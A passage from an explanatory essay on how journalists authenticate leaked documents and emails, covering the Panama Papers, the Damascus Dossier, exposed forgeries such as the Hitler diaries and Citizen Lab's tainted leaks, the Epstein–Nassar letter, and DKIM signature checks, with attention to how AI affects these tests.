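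Even so, the number of newsrooms that published the leak does not show how many times it was independently confirmed. The newsrooms all worked from the same files, and most joined after the Munich comparison. The Associated Press, which was outside the project, could not immediately verify the stories. The local checks were more independent of one another, but each covered only the documents behind that team's stories, though these were the documents most likely to include a planted forgery.

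### Replies before publication

Before publishing, reporters normally put their findings to the people named and give them time to answer, a practice called the right of reply. Its main purpose is fairness, but it also tests authenticity, because the person named often knows whether a leaked document is real.

The Slovenian boxer Dejan Zavec first denied owning a company in Anguilla that appeared in the Panama files. He later acknowledged that he had founded it and had not reported it to the tax authorities. His admission is strong evidence because it went against his interests, and his reversal shows that a first denial may be worth little. A media adviser to the Indian actress Aishwarya Rai called the information about her "totally untrue and false", and Indian authorities later opened a civil investigation into her financial affairs. The Kremlin received its questions a week before publication,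 instead of the usual several weeks, because partners in Russia needed time to get to safety. It called a press conference and accused ICIJ of preparing an "information attack", which gave reporters no information about whether the files were accurate.

Mossack Fonseca gave the most useful reply, because the firm had the originals and could have exposed a forgery by producing them. According to DW's *Panama Papers* (2016), it answered that it had set up offshore firms for a "variety of legitimate reasons" and had never faced criminal charges. This defended the business, which would be a strange response to invented documents.

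AI can weaken this test through the liar's dividend, which lets firms dismiss genuine documents as forgeries more easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of firms named in forged documents call them fake, and that 20% of firms named in genuine leaks do the same. A reply that doesn't call the documents fake then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5, or 16, in favour of authenticity. If AI makes the excuse more believable and 60% of firms named in genuine leaks now use it, the ratio falls to 8. That is still good evidence, but reporters will get such replies only half as often when a leak is genuine. A claim of forgery becomes very weak evidence, because its likelihood ratio rises from about 0.2, which should give a reporter pause, to about 0.6.

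How people react to a reporter's call can be as informative as what they say. In Georgia and Bulgaria, entire call centres appeared to empty after reporters on Scam Empire made contact. Some of the Georgian staff rushed to delete the social media profiles that had helped reporters identify them, according to OCCRP's *Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia* (2025). OCCRP's *These 81 investment platforms were part of a scam network* reports that people listed in company records as owners or representatives of the fake trading platforms mostly denied responsibility, but named others in the network as the people truly in charge. If reporters have reached the real subjects, a forger cannot produce such reactions with a text generator.

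### Patient records and a second hack

Individual reporters with laptops have also authenticated large datasets. Micah Lee, a journalist who specialises in hacked data, describes two cases in an excerpt from the book *Hacks, Leaks, and Revelations* published in The Intercept.

In late 2021 an anonymous hacker sent Lee hundreds of thousands of patient and prescription records. The records came from telehealth companies working with America's Frontline Doctors, an anti-vaccine group that promoted ineffective Covid-19 treatments such as ivermectin. The hacker claimed to have written a program that sent thousands of requests to the website of one company, Cadence Health, and got back a different patient's data each time.

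Lee first opened an account on the site. The site asked him for exactly the same kinds of information that the dataset held on each of 255,000 patients, and its category names and ID numbers also matched those in the data. This showed that whoever compiled the data knew the website, but anyone could have learned the same things by signing up, so the patients might still have been invented.

Lee then wrote a program to extract the email addresses of the 72,000 patients who had paid. A second program compared them with the addresses of about 38,000 Gab users, which a different hacker had stolen earlier that year. Gab is a social network popular with the far right and with opponents of vaccines. Several addresses were in both sets. Lee read those users' public posts and found some who had written about being patients. One had opened an account on the telehealth site and had a consultation four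 days later, according to the hacked records. About a month after that, the user posted that the doctors "finally came through" with a delivery of hydroxychloroquine and zinc.

If a forger had made up the 72,000 email addresses, probably none would have matched a Gab user. Real addresses from another stolen database would have matched a few by chance, but those users would not have posted about the right doctors at the right time. To pass this check, the forger would also have needed to get the Gab data, read the users' posts and write medical records to fit them.

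In 2021, a forger would have found it tedious to read all those posts and write records to match. A language model can now do both quickly, so the test is much weaker against a forger who has the Gab data. The forger would still have to guess that Lee would check the records against Gab. A reporter today could make that guess harder by choosing an unexpected reference record, or could call some of the patients.

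The matches also covered very few people. They were good evidence that the dataset as a whole came from real patients, which is what Lee wanted to know, but they would not have helped detect a forgery that added one famous politician to the genuine list.

### Messages downloaded again from Twitter

The second case began in 2018, when a long-term WikiLeaks volunteer sent The Intercept a private Twitter conversation among WikiLeaks and its biggest supporters. The volunteer, who used the name Hazelpress and later came forward as Mary-Emma Holly, had spent four hours scrolling back through two and a half years of conversation and saved 11,000 messages as a web page.

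A saved web page is easy to edit, so the file proved very little. Lee reasoned that he could confirm whether the messages were real by checking Twitter's own servers, because only a Twitter insider could make false messages appear there, and even an insider would find it extremely hard. Holly gave him her username and password. Lee logged in, found the same conversation and saw that the verified WikiLeaks account often posted in it. He then used a program called DMArchiver to download the whole conversation again, with exact timestamps, and compare it with Holly's version.

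This is the strongest test in any of these cases. Lee did not need to trust Holly or judge whether the messages sounded like WikiLeaks. To pass it, a forger would have had to break into Twitter or recruit somebody there. Text generators don't help with either, though AI systems that are good at hacking might help with the break-in.

A forger could cheat more easily by opening several accounts, having AI write a long conversation between them and posting it. A fresh download would then return the staged conversation. But the forger could not have posted as the verified WikiLeaks account without taking it over. Twitter also set the timestamps, so the forger could not have backdated the messages and would have had to start posting in 2015 to stage a conversation from that year.

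The test has other limits. It identifies an account, not the person typing, which is why Lee writes that Julian Assange "presumably" controlled the WikiLeaks account. It shows only what was on the server on the day of the download, and Holly had already deleted her other conversations, so it could not show that the record was complete. It also requires a source who will share a login and a service that still holds the data. DMArchiver stopped working after Twitter made changes. Reporters can rarely do anything similar with a law firm's internal files, because the original server belongs to the firm. Email signatures sometimes allow a comparable check without access to the server.

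### The Damascus Dossier

ICIJ described in some detail how it worked on the Damascus Dossier, a leak from December 2025. The German broadcaster NDR had obtained two datasets from different sources. One held more than 134,000 files from the intelligence services of Bashar al-Assad's Syria. The other held more than 70,000 files and photographs, including over 33,000 pictures of prisoners who had died.

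More is public about the origin of the photographs than about the origin of the Panama Papers. According to ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Damascus Dossier investigation*, the photographs' source headed the Evidence Preservation Unit of the military police in Damascus from 2020 to 2024 and secured the hard drive during the uprising that toppled Assad. The data then reached NDR through third parties, whom ICIJ does not name and who could in principle have altered it.

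ICIJ's *Inside the Damascus Dossier* describes how journalists analysed the pictures. The folders followed a strict order of year, month, day and photographer, and their names contained the numbers officials had given the detainees. The data team counted these numbers by hand and reached a total of more than 10,200 bodies. Twelve journalists then examined a random sample of 540 photographs, using a questionnaire a forensic expert had helped design. A second journalist reviewed each picture, and a third check resolved any differences. Nearly three-quarters of the bodies showed signs of starvation.

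ICIJ gives a 98% confidence level for the sample, which corresponds to a margin of error of about five percentage points. Sampling is a good way to describe 33,000 photographs without making anyone look at them all. But it only estimates what the photographs show, on the assumption that they are real. If someone had planted ten false photographs, the sample would have had only about a 15% chance of including any of them, and the journalists were looking for injuries rather than signs of forgery.

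NDR used optical character recognition, which turns pictures of writing into text, to extract Arabic from the cards and labels in the images. ICIJ translated the results, and Arabic-speaking journalists helped check them. The team took 323 names from the photographs this way. In its annual report, ICIJ (2026) describes its newest tools more generally as powered by machine learning and adding "depth and efficiency". In the published method, the team used software to find and transcribe names but not to decide whether a photograph was authentic.

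Evidence from outside the leak varies in strength. The Irish Times' *Inside Assad's surveillance state* (2025) notes that the documents back up what Syrian exiles had said for years. This is weak evidence of authenticity, because a forger would naturally make documents fit well-known accounts. ICIJ's *Damascus Dossier* also cites interviews with seven families whose relatives' deaths appear in the records. A family that can recognise a relative's face in a photograph provides much better evidence than one that has heard nothing for ten years and may be unable to contradict a false death record.

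According to ICIJ, the journalists learned during their work that German prosecutors and a Syrian human rights group in Germany had received the photographs independently. The value of these copies as evidence depends on where they came from. If they all came from the same hard drive, a match would show only that nobody had altered the pictures after they were copied. A match with a copy from a different official would be far stronger evidence, because a forger would have had to reach both sources. ICIJ does not describe any comparison of the copies.

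Image generators can make a convincing photograph of a body with a numbered card. Keeping the same body consistent from several angles, thousands of times over, is harder, but verifiers would be unwise to rely on that difficulty for long. The source's named position and the copies held by others are better reasons to trust the pictures than their appearance.

Useful second copies probably exist more often than reporters can obtain them. *ICBC serves firms linked to oligarchs, autocrats to push China’s agenda* (Alecci, 2026) describes a leak of 4.8 million records from the London units of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. *Anatomy of a Chinese loanbook* (Ajiri, 2026) analyses more than 200 of the bank's loan agreements and amendments, 102 of which also involved the Bank of China. Lenders who share a loan normally keep their own copies of the contract, so a forged agreement would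 not match the other bank's copy, which AI can't change. But the other bank has little reason to show its copy to a journalist, and an internal email about the same loan may have no counterpart elsewhere.

### Success stories and missing failures

Later events support the authenticity of the Panama Papers as a whole. In 2018, ICIJ's *New Panama Papers leak reveals Mossack Fonseca’s chaotic scramble* drew on a second leak, whose documents from 2016 and 2017 show the firm struggling to identify its own clients. Governments have recovered more than $1.36 billion in taxes, fines and penalties after inquiries that the files prompted, and they would not have collected so much if the accounts were invented. The files also led to a trial in Cologne, according to ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers*.

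None of these methods would reliably reveal one false memo among the 11.5 million files in the Panama Papers. If someone had planted one and nobody noticed, the project would still be considered a verification success. The same is true of the other cases, which are famous because reporters believed the documents and published them. Newsrooms seldom announce which leaks they rejected, or why, and Lee ignores most of the datasets that arrive, for lack of time. These histories therefore cannot be used to work out how often the methods miss a forgery.

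The published accounts are also short. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* introduces classified documents that reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, and it covers their authenticity in a few lines. It names two experts who confirmed the papers, mentions several anonymous intelligence sources, and says two people recognised an official's signature. Image software can copy a signature from any scanned order, so the signature by itself adds little. The experts may have had much better reasons for confirming the papers, but readers cannot tell what they were.

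Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of the checks could expose a source or help future forgers. Lee advises reporters to explain at least briefly what makes them confident, and to say plainly when their newsroom publishes data it could not authenticate. For the Panama Papers, that explanation could have included how many documents Ryle and his colleagues compared in Munich and how many failed to match. ICIJ's tenth-anniversary history says only that they compared documents for hours and that the records matched.

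## Forged and altered documents that passed as genuine

Several forgeries that fooled newsrooms were later exposed and are well documented. They are a biased sample, because undetected forgeries can't be studied, but they show how checks fail. Competent checkers often relied on something the forger had supplied, or took the holder's word for who had written a document.

### Handwriting samples from the same forger

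In April 1983 the West German magazine Stern announced that it had Hitler's diaries, about 60 handwritten volumes. Konrad Kujau, a petty criminal who dealt in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them and sold them through a Stern reporter, Gerd Heidemann.

Two of Stern's experts, Max Frei-Sulzer and Ordway Hilton, compared pages from the diaries with supposed samples of Hitler's handwriting and correctly concluded that the same person had written both. According to the reference site Dummies, neither man knew that the samples came from the same source as the diaries. Crime Library's *Konrad Kujau's Hitler Diaries* adds that Kujau had forged the samples too, so the experts had only matched his writing to his own. John Drewe had to plant false records in museum archives to have forgeries checked against false evidence, whereas Kujau's own customer gave the forged samples to the examiners.

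The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, whom Rupert Murdoch flew in to assess the diaries, also accepted them at first. The size of the collection impressed him, since a forger would hardly need to write 60 volumes when a few would have made him rich. But the House of the Wannsee Conference's *Kujau's Hitler and the Wannsee Conference* recounts that Kujau kept writing because Heidemann kept buying. Even when forgers worked by hand, then, a collection's size was an unreliable sign of authenticity if somebody was paying for the labour.

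Secrecy kept the Hitler diaries away from people who might have exposed them sooner. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Josef Henke, who was responsible for Nazi party records at West Germany's Federal Archives, describes a visit from two Stern journalists in April 1982, a year before the magazine announced the diaries. They told him that Stern had obtained a large collection of party material from private hands, and showed him several sheets "without any registry context". Henke could not tell from the sheets which office had filed them or what had been filed beside them, information that archivists rely on heavily.

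Specialists quickly exposed the Hitler diaries as forgeries once they could examine whole volumes. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* (1983) called the fabrication "astonishingly inept". The paper contained a whitener that did not exist until 1954, the bindings contained polyester, and the glue on the labels contained post-war chemicals. All the labels had been typed on one machine from 1925. Its age fit the story, but a label dated 1943 showed no more wear on the keys than one dated 1934. The *Hitler Diaries* entry on Encyclopedia.com says that the forger had beaten the paper with a hammer and stained it with tea to make it look old.

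Hans Booms, the head of the Federal Archives, dated Kujau's work to about 1964, while an ink test pointed to the year before the examination. The discrepancy hardly mattered, because the paper contained a substance from 1954 and so could not have been used for a diary in the 1930s.

Some people had spotted the forgery without a laboratory. The New York autograph dealer Charles Hamilton looked at photocopies of a few excerpts and found the writing too smooth and consistent. Time quotes him as saying that Hitler's lines fell at the end of a sentence and these did not. Hamilton was right, but an outsider in April 1983 would have had trouble knowing whether to believe him or the two examiners. The text was easier to check, because Kujau had copied much of it from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, including its mistakes. A repeated mistake is strong evidence of copying,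 and it can still expose a forger who feeds published sources to a language model.

Few experts saw the volumes even after the scandal. The broadcaster NDR did not put all of them online, with annotations, until February 2023, according to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*. The two scholars NDR asked to read them immediately recognised Holocaust denial in the text. For 40 years the press had mostly treated Kujau as an entertaining swindler, and the forgery's political purpose had gone undiscussed.

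### Photocopies that nobody could trace

Tests of paper, glue and thread need the original. CBS News had no originals to test when it reported on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard on 8 September 2004, two months before the presidential election. The broadcast relied partly on memos that described pressure to treat Bush favourably and seemed to come from the private files of his former commander, Jerry Killian, who had died in 1984.

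CBS had photocopies from Bill Burkett, a former officer in the Texas Army National Guard. Burkett first named a fellow officer as his source. He later said that a woman called Lucy Ramirez, whom nobody found, had arranged for him to receive the papers, and that he had burned the originals after copying them.

Examiners could compare the signatures on the copies with Killian's known signature, but a match would not prove the memos genuine, because a real signature can be photocopied onto a new page. The typing was better evidence. Within hours of the broadcast, bloggers pointed out that the letters were spaced proportionally, as in a word processor, and one found that Microsoft Word's default settings reproduced a memo almost exactly. Defenders replied, correctly, that some office machines of the early 1970s could also space letters proportionally, but such a machine would still have had to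 match Word's typeface and line breaks by coincidence.

CBS said on 20 September that it could not prove the memos were authentic and should not have used them. The network appointed an outside panel, which consulted the typewriter specialist Peter Tytell. He concluded that a computer had produced the memos. In its January 2005 report, the panel did not call them forgeries, but it faulted CBS for failing to authenticate them or trace their origin.

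CBS staff were also wrongly reassured when they showed the memos to the White House on the day of the broadcast and officials did not dispute them. Silence is good evidence that documents are genuine when it comes from someone who holds the originals, as Mossack Fonseca did. Bush's staff could not know what a dead officer had kept in his private files, so their silence was very weak evidence.

Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said that she had not typed the memos but that they reflected what Killian thought. If she was right, the forged memos were at least partly true, like the medieval charters that clergy wrote to record real grants. Even so, public debate shifted from Bush's service to the memos' typefaces.

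A forger today could ask a language model which machines an air base used in 1972 and use software to imitate the output of one. The gap in Burkett's account would be harder to fill, because AI cannot supply a sheet of paper that has aged for 30 years, or someone to meet a reporter as Lucy Ramirez and explain how she got it.

### How someone altered David Satter's report

Kujau wrote his documents from scratch, but a thief with genuine documents can often achieve more by changing a few lines, because everything around the change is real. Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2017) traced one such case in detail in *Tainted Leaks*, which introduced the term "tainted leak". They worked at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying.

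The victim was David Satter, a journalist and Kremlin critic whom Russia had banned in 2013. On 5 October 2016 he received an email that imitated a Google security warning, and two days later a second one. He clicked the password-change link in the second email and typed his password into a fake Google page. He had temporarily turned off two-factor authentication, so the password was enough to log in. Google's records show that someone soon logged in to his account from a server in Romania. The same server hosted the fake page, so it probably downloaded his email automatically.

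On 22 October CyberBerkut, which presents itself as a group of pro-Russian activist hackers, posted several of Satter's documents. Hulcoop and colleagues saw no sign of tampering in most of them. The exception was his report to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-making body. The report was about an investigative reporting project at the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. CyberBerkut posted it as screenshots, which lack the original file's metadata.

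The forger first made the project look bigger by removing or changing references to Radio Liberty and deleting a note about one of its translators, so that one station's programme read like a campaign across the Russian media. The forger also cut a clause that mentioned Radio Liberty and the risks of writing "without the protection of a full time job". Hulcoop and colleagues suggest that this cut may also have made the work look more clandestine.

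The list of articles then grew from 14 to 24. The ten additions, almost all of them real articles, mostly concerned the wealth of people close to President Putin. Several were by Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician and anti-corruption campaigner, which made him appear to be working for American money.

According to the altered report, one of the articles, a piece by the journalist Elena Vinogradova about senior officials and businessmen, would appear in the newspaper Vedomosti on 24 or 25 October, just after CyberBerkut's post. The forger may have learned this by spying on Vinogradova or on someone who knew her plans. But Hulcoop and colleagues could not find a published article that matched the description, so the forger may equally have invented it or guessed wrong.

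The remaining changes were bookkeeping. The forger adjusted dates and totals so that the longer list would fit the period the report covered.

Ordinary checks would have been unlikely to expose this forgery. Satter had written a report on the project, and a reporter who looked up the added articles would have found nearly all of them, with the right authors. The document falsely claimed that the project had paid for them, and no public register would have shown that it hadn't. Russia's state news agency RIA Novosti cited the document as evidence of "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin and his circle. The forgery had inflated that number, since Satter had listed only 14.

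Comparing the leak with Satter's own copy exposed all of this. In Just Security's *Q & A With Citizen Lab on “Tainted Leaks”* (2017), John Scott-Railton, a co-author of the study, likened the method to running "track changes" on a disinformation campaign. Every insertion and deletion was visible, so nobody had to judge whether a sentence sounded like Satter. The method depends on the victim's copy being the real one. Someone embarrassed by a genuine leak could doctor a copy and present it as the original, so a second copy from the recipient, here the endowment, would make the comparison much stronger.

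In 2017 the effort involved was also a clue to who was responsible. The phishing emails used a link-shortening service that numbered its links in sequence, so Hulcoop and colleagues could look up neighbouring links. They found 218 other targets in at least 39 countries. Using the stolen mail would have required staff who could read more than a dozen languages, and altering documents quickly would have required still more people. Hulcoop and colleagues thought this probably took a government's resources, and they considered the evidence of Russian sponsorship strong but circumstantial.

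That argument is weaker now. Adding a false line to a genuine document was always easy, but finding the right place for it used to take people who knew the subject. A language model can now read a stolen mailbox in any major language, pick out the report in which ten extra lines would do the most damage, and write those lines in the author's style.

### Two versions of the Open Society files

In November 2015, CyberBerkut had also released altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros, which had suffered a breach that year. DC Leaks, another site that published hacked material, later posted the same documents unaltered. Foreign Policy magazine compared the two sets in 2016 and identified several alterations. Citizen Lab confirmed them, found more, and obtained the originals from the foundations' IT staff. Citizen Lab disclosed that the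 Open Society Foundations help fund its research.

The forger's main aim was again to make Navalny look like a foreign client. The forger added a row to a budget to show money for his Foundation for Fighting Corruption, but typed a dollar amount in the approval date column. In a strategy paper, the forger added the same foundation and, further on, three Russian media outlets, where they changed "news site" to "news sites" but forgot to delete the "an" in front. The forger also altered a third document, about Russia's law on non-governmental organisations, to show Navalny's foundation receiving money through the Russian company Yandex.

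Software would now catch both slips before release, so checkers can't count on finding similar ones. The second version is much better evidence. The foundations had no control over what DC Leaks posted, and its copies matched their originals, so the finding did not rest only on the victim's word. Anyone could also repeat the comparison using public files. But it was luck that a second version existed, and a more careful operator would have released only one. Scott-Railton said it was easy to imagine that the two releases were poorly coordinated, though he could not be sure.

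### What it costs a victim to prove a forgery

Satter and the foundations had to show private files to outsiders. Hulcoop and colleagues point out that other victims may be unwilling or have no legal right to do this. A forger can exploit this by altering a sensitive document. For example, a charity that wants to prove one line of a budget false might have to publish the true version, revealing whom it supports in a dangerous country.

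Navalny was in a worse position because he had never held the documents. People whose names a forger adds to an organisation's budget can deny receiving the money, but they do not have the original page to prove it. They may not even know which of the other lines are real. They have to persuade the organisation to release the original, and it may prefer to say nothing.

Delay also helps the forger, because people may already believe the false version by the time journalists finish a careful comparison. Hulcoop and colleagues cite research suggesting that a direct denial can help a rumour spread, because repeating the rumour makes it easier to absorb.

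A victim can limit the harm of disclosing the originals by showing them in confidence to a few people whom others trust. Readers must then rely on those people, and may reasonably ask who pays them. Citizen Lab's funding matters little for the Open Society files because anyone could compare the two public versions, but it would matter more if only one version had been public.

Confidential inspection also takes time for each document. If a thief uses AI to alter a hundred reports instead of one, the victim has to find and disclose a hundred originals. Proving that a few of the reports are forged would give readers a reason to distrust the rest of the release, but it would not clear a person named only in files that nobody has compared with the originals.

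### What was false in the Macron leak

On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, someone posted a large set of files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Many people regard it as the best-known tainted leak, but Hulcoop and colleagues give much weaker evidence that it was tainted than they give in the Satter case.

The clearest forgery appeared several days before that collection was released, when falsified documents circulated with a story alleging that Macron held foreign bank accounts. The story was soon discredited. When the larger collection came out, the campaign said almost immediately that it contained fakes. The French electoral authority also referred to fakes when it recommended that the media not relay the material.

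About three weeks later, Hulcoop and colleagues wrote that falsified documents appeared to be mixed with real ones and that much about the case was still uncertain. They did not compare altered files with originals, as they had for Satter. The bank account papers were therefore false, but the claim that the main collection contained fakes rested largely on the word of the campaign, which had the most to gain if people doubted the documents. The electoral authority's warning would add independent support only if officials had examined the files themselves.

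After the vote, campaign staff said that the stolen material probably included fakes they had created to waste the intruders' time. If so, a fake in the release does not prove that the hackers forged anything. Such decoys would also pass some good tests, because they would have come from the campaign's computers and would match the campaign's own files.

Hulcoop and colleagues suggest that the campaign's warning made journalists less eager to report what they found in the final days. But a candidate whose leaked files were all genuine could issue the same warning, because it did not require anyone to identify a fake. A claim that a particular line in a budget is false can be tested against the original, and the person making it risks being caught in a lie. Reporters should give much less weight to a general statement that a release contains forgeries than to a specific claim like this.

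### A fake letter in the government's files

The letter to Larry Nassar passed as Epstein's for two and a half years before the public could read it. In 2023 the Associated Press obtained more than 4,000 pages of prison records, which Sisak and Balsamo (2023) used in *New details about Jeffrey Epstein's jail suicide* to report that Epstein had tried to contact Nassar by mail. The letter was not among the records, and the report relied on an email from the investigator who had found it in the jail's mail room. The investigator thought that Epstein had mailed the letter and the mail service had returned it, but this seems to have been a guess based on the outside of the envelope, because the same email asked whether to open it.

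The Department of Justice published a letter purportedly from Jeffrey Epstein to Larry Nassar on 23 December 2025, in a batch of about 30,000 pages. The letter came with no explanation, according to Malashenko (2025), in *DoJ DENIES Epstein Letter To Larry Nassar Mentioning 'Our President' Is Real*. The writer said that "our president" shared Epstein and Nassar's love of young girls, and a Facebook post presented this as Epstein's admission that Trump had abused young girls. At 1:30 p.m. the department said it was looking into the letter's validity, and just under two hours later it said the FBI had confirmed the letter was fake.

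The postmark is the best evidence for that conclusion. The FBI's *Request for Laboratory Examinations*, written in July 2020, gives it as "NOVA 220 13 August 2019", three days after Epstein's death. The date alone would not be decisive, because Fox and Sneed note in *DOJ says letter signed by ‘J. Epstein’ and referencing ‘our president’ is fake* that prison staff may inspect outgoing mail and delay it. The place is harder to explain, because a letter from a Manhattan jail to an address in Arizona had no obvious reason to pass through northern Virginia.

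The return address is more ambiguous than the department suggested. The department said the address did not list the jail where Epstein was held. The FBI's request records it as "Manhattan Correctional, NYC NY 10007", and Epstein was in the Metropolitan Correctional Center in Manhattan. A prisoner might get the name wrong in that way, and it was close enough for the envelope to reach the jail. The missing inmate number is more suspicious, because outgoing mail had to carry one. But including the number would have proved little, since the Bureau of Prisons lets anyone look it up online.

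The handwriting evidence is weak, at least in the published files. The FBI's New York office asked the bureau's laboratory to compare the letter with papers from Epstein's cell. A third-party search site has a copy of the reply, the FBI's *Laboratory Report* (2020), with evidence numbers that match the request. The examiners wrote that they could not make a meaningful comparison because they had no verified sample of Epstein's writing that was similar enough in style, wording and format. They called the papers from the cell his "purported known writing" and suggested looking for verified examples, such as business letters and cancelled cheques. Stern's experts might have exposed Kujau if they had insisted on samples of verified origin.

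Five years later the department said that the writing "does not appear to match" Epstein's. Fox and Sneed observed that the department did not attribute this finding to the 2020 analysis. It may have relied on a later examination, or someone may have just compared the letter with other papers. When FOX 2 Detroit asked the FBI what steps it had taken, a spokesperson referred the station back to the department. The department also did not say who had forged the letter or why, according to NOTUS's *DOJ Claims Letter From Epstein That Referenced Trump Is Fake*.

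Even setting the handwriting aside, the letter is probably a fake. It begins by telling Nassar that "as you know by now" the writer has taken the "short route" home. A suicide note might begin that way, but so might a hoax by someone who had read about Epstein's death and posted the letter from Virginia three days later.

Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the department sometimes releases fakes "because they simply are in our possession", according to The Daily Wire. An official release can prove only that the government possessed a document. The government's custody records for the letter rule out a forgery made in 2025 to embarrass Trump, but they cannot establish who wrote it, because it was written before the jail received the envelope.

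Anyone could also have put a forged letter into the archive. The sender needed a stamp, a false return address and an addressee who had moved. Nassar was no longer at the Arizona prison, so the postal service returned the letter to Epstein's jail, which reported it to the FBI. Any agency that keeps letters and tips from the public can acquire forgeries in a similar way, and AI allows one person to send thousands in different writing styles. A reporter who finds such a letter in an official release can be confident that the agency held it, but needs evidence from before it arrived, such as a postmark from the wrong state, to find out who wrote it.

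## Email signatures as proof, and how they can fail

The postmark on the Nassar letter was useful evidence because the postal service made it before the envelope reached the jail. Many emails carry a much stronger mark of the same kind, a digital signature that the sender's mail server adds when it sends the message. A language model can imitate a person's style, but it can't produce a valid signature without the server's private key, so AI-generated text has done little to weaken this check. The check can still fail because most old emails have no signature, thieves can steal keys, and computers can almost break some of the keys that mail servers used for years.

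### What the mail server signs

Early email let anyone put any name in the "From" line, which spammers exploited. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets a receiving server confirm that a message came from the domain it names, such as gmail.com. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, divides the process into setup, signing and checking.

During setup, the domain's operator gives the mail server a private key and publishes the matching public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to look up internet addresses.

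When a user sends a message, the server computes a hash of the body, including any attachments, and puts it in a new header, one of the lines of technical information that mail programs usually hide. This header also contains the domain and a label, called the selector, that identifies which public key to fetch. The server then signs this header together with several others, usually including the sender, recipient, subject and date.

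The receiving server fetches the public key and checks the hash and the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the message since it was signed. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) gives the example of a Gmail message with the selector 20230601, for which the server looks up 20230601._domainkey.gmail.com.

A reporter who gets the message ten years later can repeat the check if they have the public key and the original file with its headers. The check doesn't work on a printout or screenshot, so nobody can run it on the emails in the Justice Department's Epstein release, which are PDF pages.

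A valid signature shows that this exact text was signed with the domain's private key, which the domain's mail server normally holds. It doesn't show who typed the text or whether it is true. If an assistant or an intruder with the password sends a message from the account, the server still signs it. Deleting an email leaves the signatures on all the others valid, so a collection with only valid signatures can still lack the most important messages.

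The date on a signed email may be wrong, because the sender's own program often writes it. The signing key offers a rough check. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, according to *Ok Google*, a 2020 Cryptography Engineering post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. If an intruder had broken into a Gmail account in 2020 and sent a message dated 2014, it would have been signed with the wrong key.

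Signatures in a stolen mailbox are also more useful for verifying the emails its owner received than the ones the owner sent. The sending server adds the signature after the owner hits send, so the copy in the "Sent" folder usually has none. A reporter who wants to check what the owner wrote needs the recipient's copy. A signed reply that quotes the owner is weaker evidence, because the person replying could have edited the quotation.

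A failed check is poor evidence of forgery, because a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of a genuine message will break its signature. A missing signature can be more informative, depending on the sender. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the genuine messages from one provider in a given year still have valid signatures, and that a forger can never make one. Then 5% of genuine messages and 100% of forgeries lack a valid signature, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message without one is forged. If the sender's office signed only 20% of its mail, the ratio is 0.8, and a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery.

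Checkers should also confirm that the signature covers the whole message. Specter and colleagues note that the standard lets a server leave part of a message unsigned, though few do. Someone could add text to an unsigned part and the signature would still verify.

### The emails from Epstein's Yahoo account

Bloomberg News (2025) tested the authenticity of about 18,000 emails to and from Jeffrey Epstein before publishing stories based on them. The emails came from his Yahoo account and were separate from the government's release. The reporters validated roughly 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022, when DKIM was in wide use. The share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020 as more mail servers adopted the system.

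The reporters also compared the domain that signed each message with the domain in its "From" line, and the two matched for 55% of the messages. They inspected the others by hand, and all came from known mailing list providers and similar services, which sign mail on behalf of their customers. If the 55% refers to the validated messages, only about a quarter of the emails from those years had a valid signature from the sender's own domain. Many of the messages DKIM confirmed may have been newsletters, which nobody had much reason to forge.

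*How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes the reporters as saying that the account was most active before DKIM signatures were common, so they could not use them to recheck many of the older messages. They turned to the headers, some of which recorded whether a message had passed the receiving server's checks on arrival. Fewer than 1% of these recorded results were failures, and a manual review of the failures found no foul play.

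A forger can type a recorded result like any other text, though. The reporters responded that the header formats matched what each provider used at the time, and that generating so many documents with consistent metadata and content across two decades would be difficult. This is the long-standing argument that forgery would take too much work, but software can now write consistent headers too. The argument was still reasonable for this collection because the reporters had also confirmed parts of it with outside sources and with people involved, but it would be much weaker by itself.

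Bloomberg appropriately concluded only that its tests had "strongly authenticated a portion of the emails", confirmed the sources of important enclosures and found no meaningful evidence of fakery. Four independent experts reviewed the methods. The reporters found evidence that someone had deleted some emails.

### The drive attributed to Hunter Biden

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, the New York Post published material from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had supposedly left with a repairman. The newspaper alleged that Hunter Biden's business deals had also enriched his father. According to The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), Republicans hailed the laptop as evidence of wrongdoing, while Democrats suggested that someone had manipulated it and it might include misinformation planted by the Russian government.

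People who had the material tried to overcome the press's doubts about its source by giving one 2015 email to the security researcher Rob Graham, who checked its DKIM signature. The check provided excellent evidence about that email but very little about the rest, because the people promoting the material had chosen which email to test.

In 2021, The Washington Post obtained a copy on a portable hard drive from a conservative political researcher. It gave the drive to two security experts who worked independently, Green of Johns Hopkins University and Jake Williams. Between them, they verified the signatures on nearly 22,000 of the drive's nearly 129,000 emails, about 17%. This ruled out that someone had invented the whole collection.

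The experts could say little about the other files. emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said*, from a blog scornful of the Republican account, quotes the newspaper's longer story on why. People other than Hunter Biden had written files to the drive before and after the first New York Post articles, and repeated handling had deleted logs that examiners need. Green compared the drive to a crime scene where police officers had left hamburger wrappers.

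Neither expert found clear evidence of tampering. Williams added that several things that would have helped detect it were missing, so the clean result was weak evidence that none had occurred.

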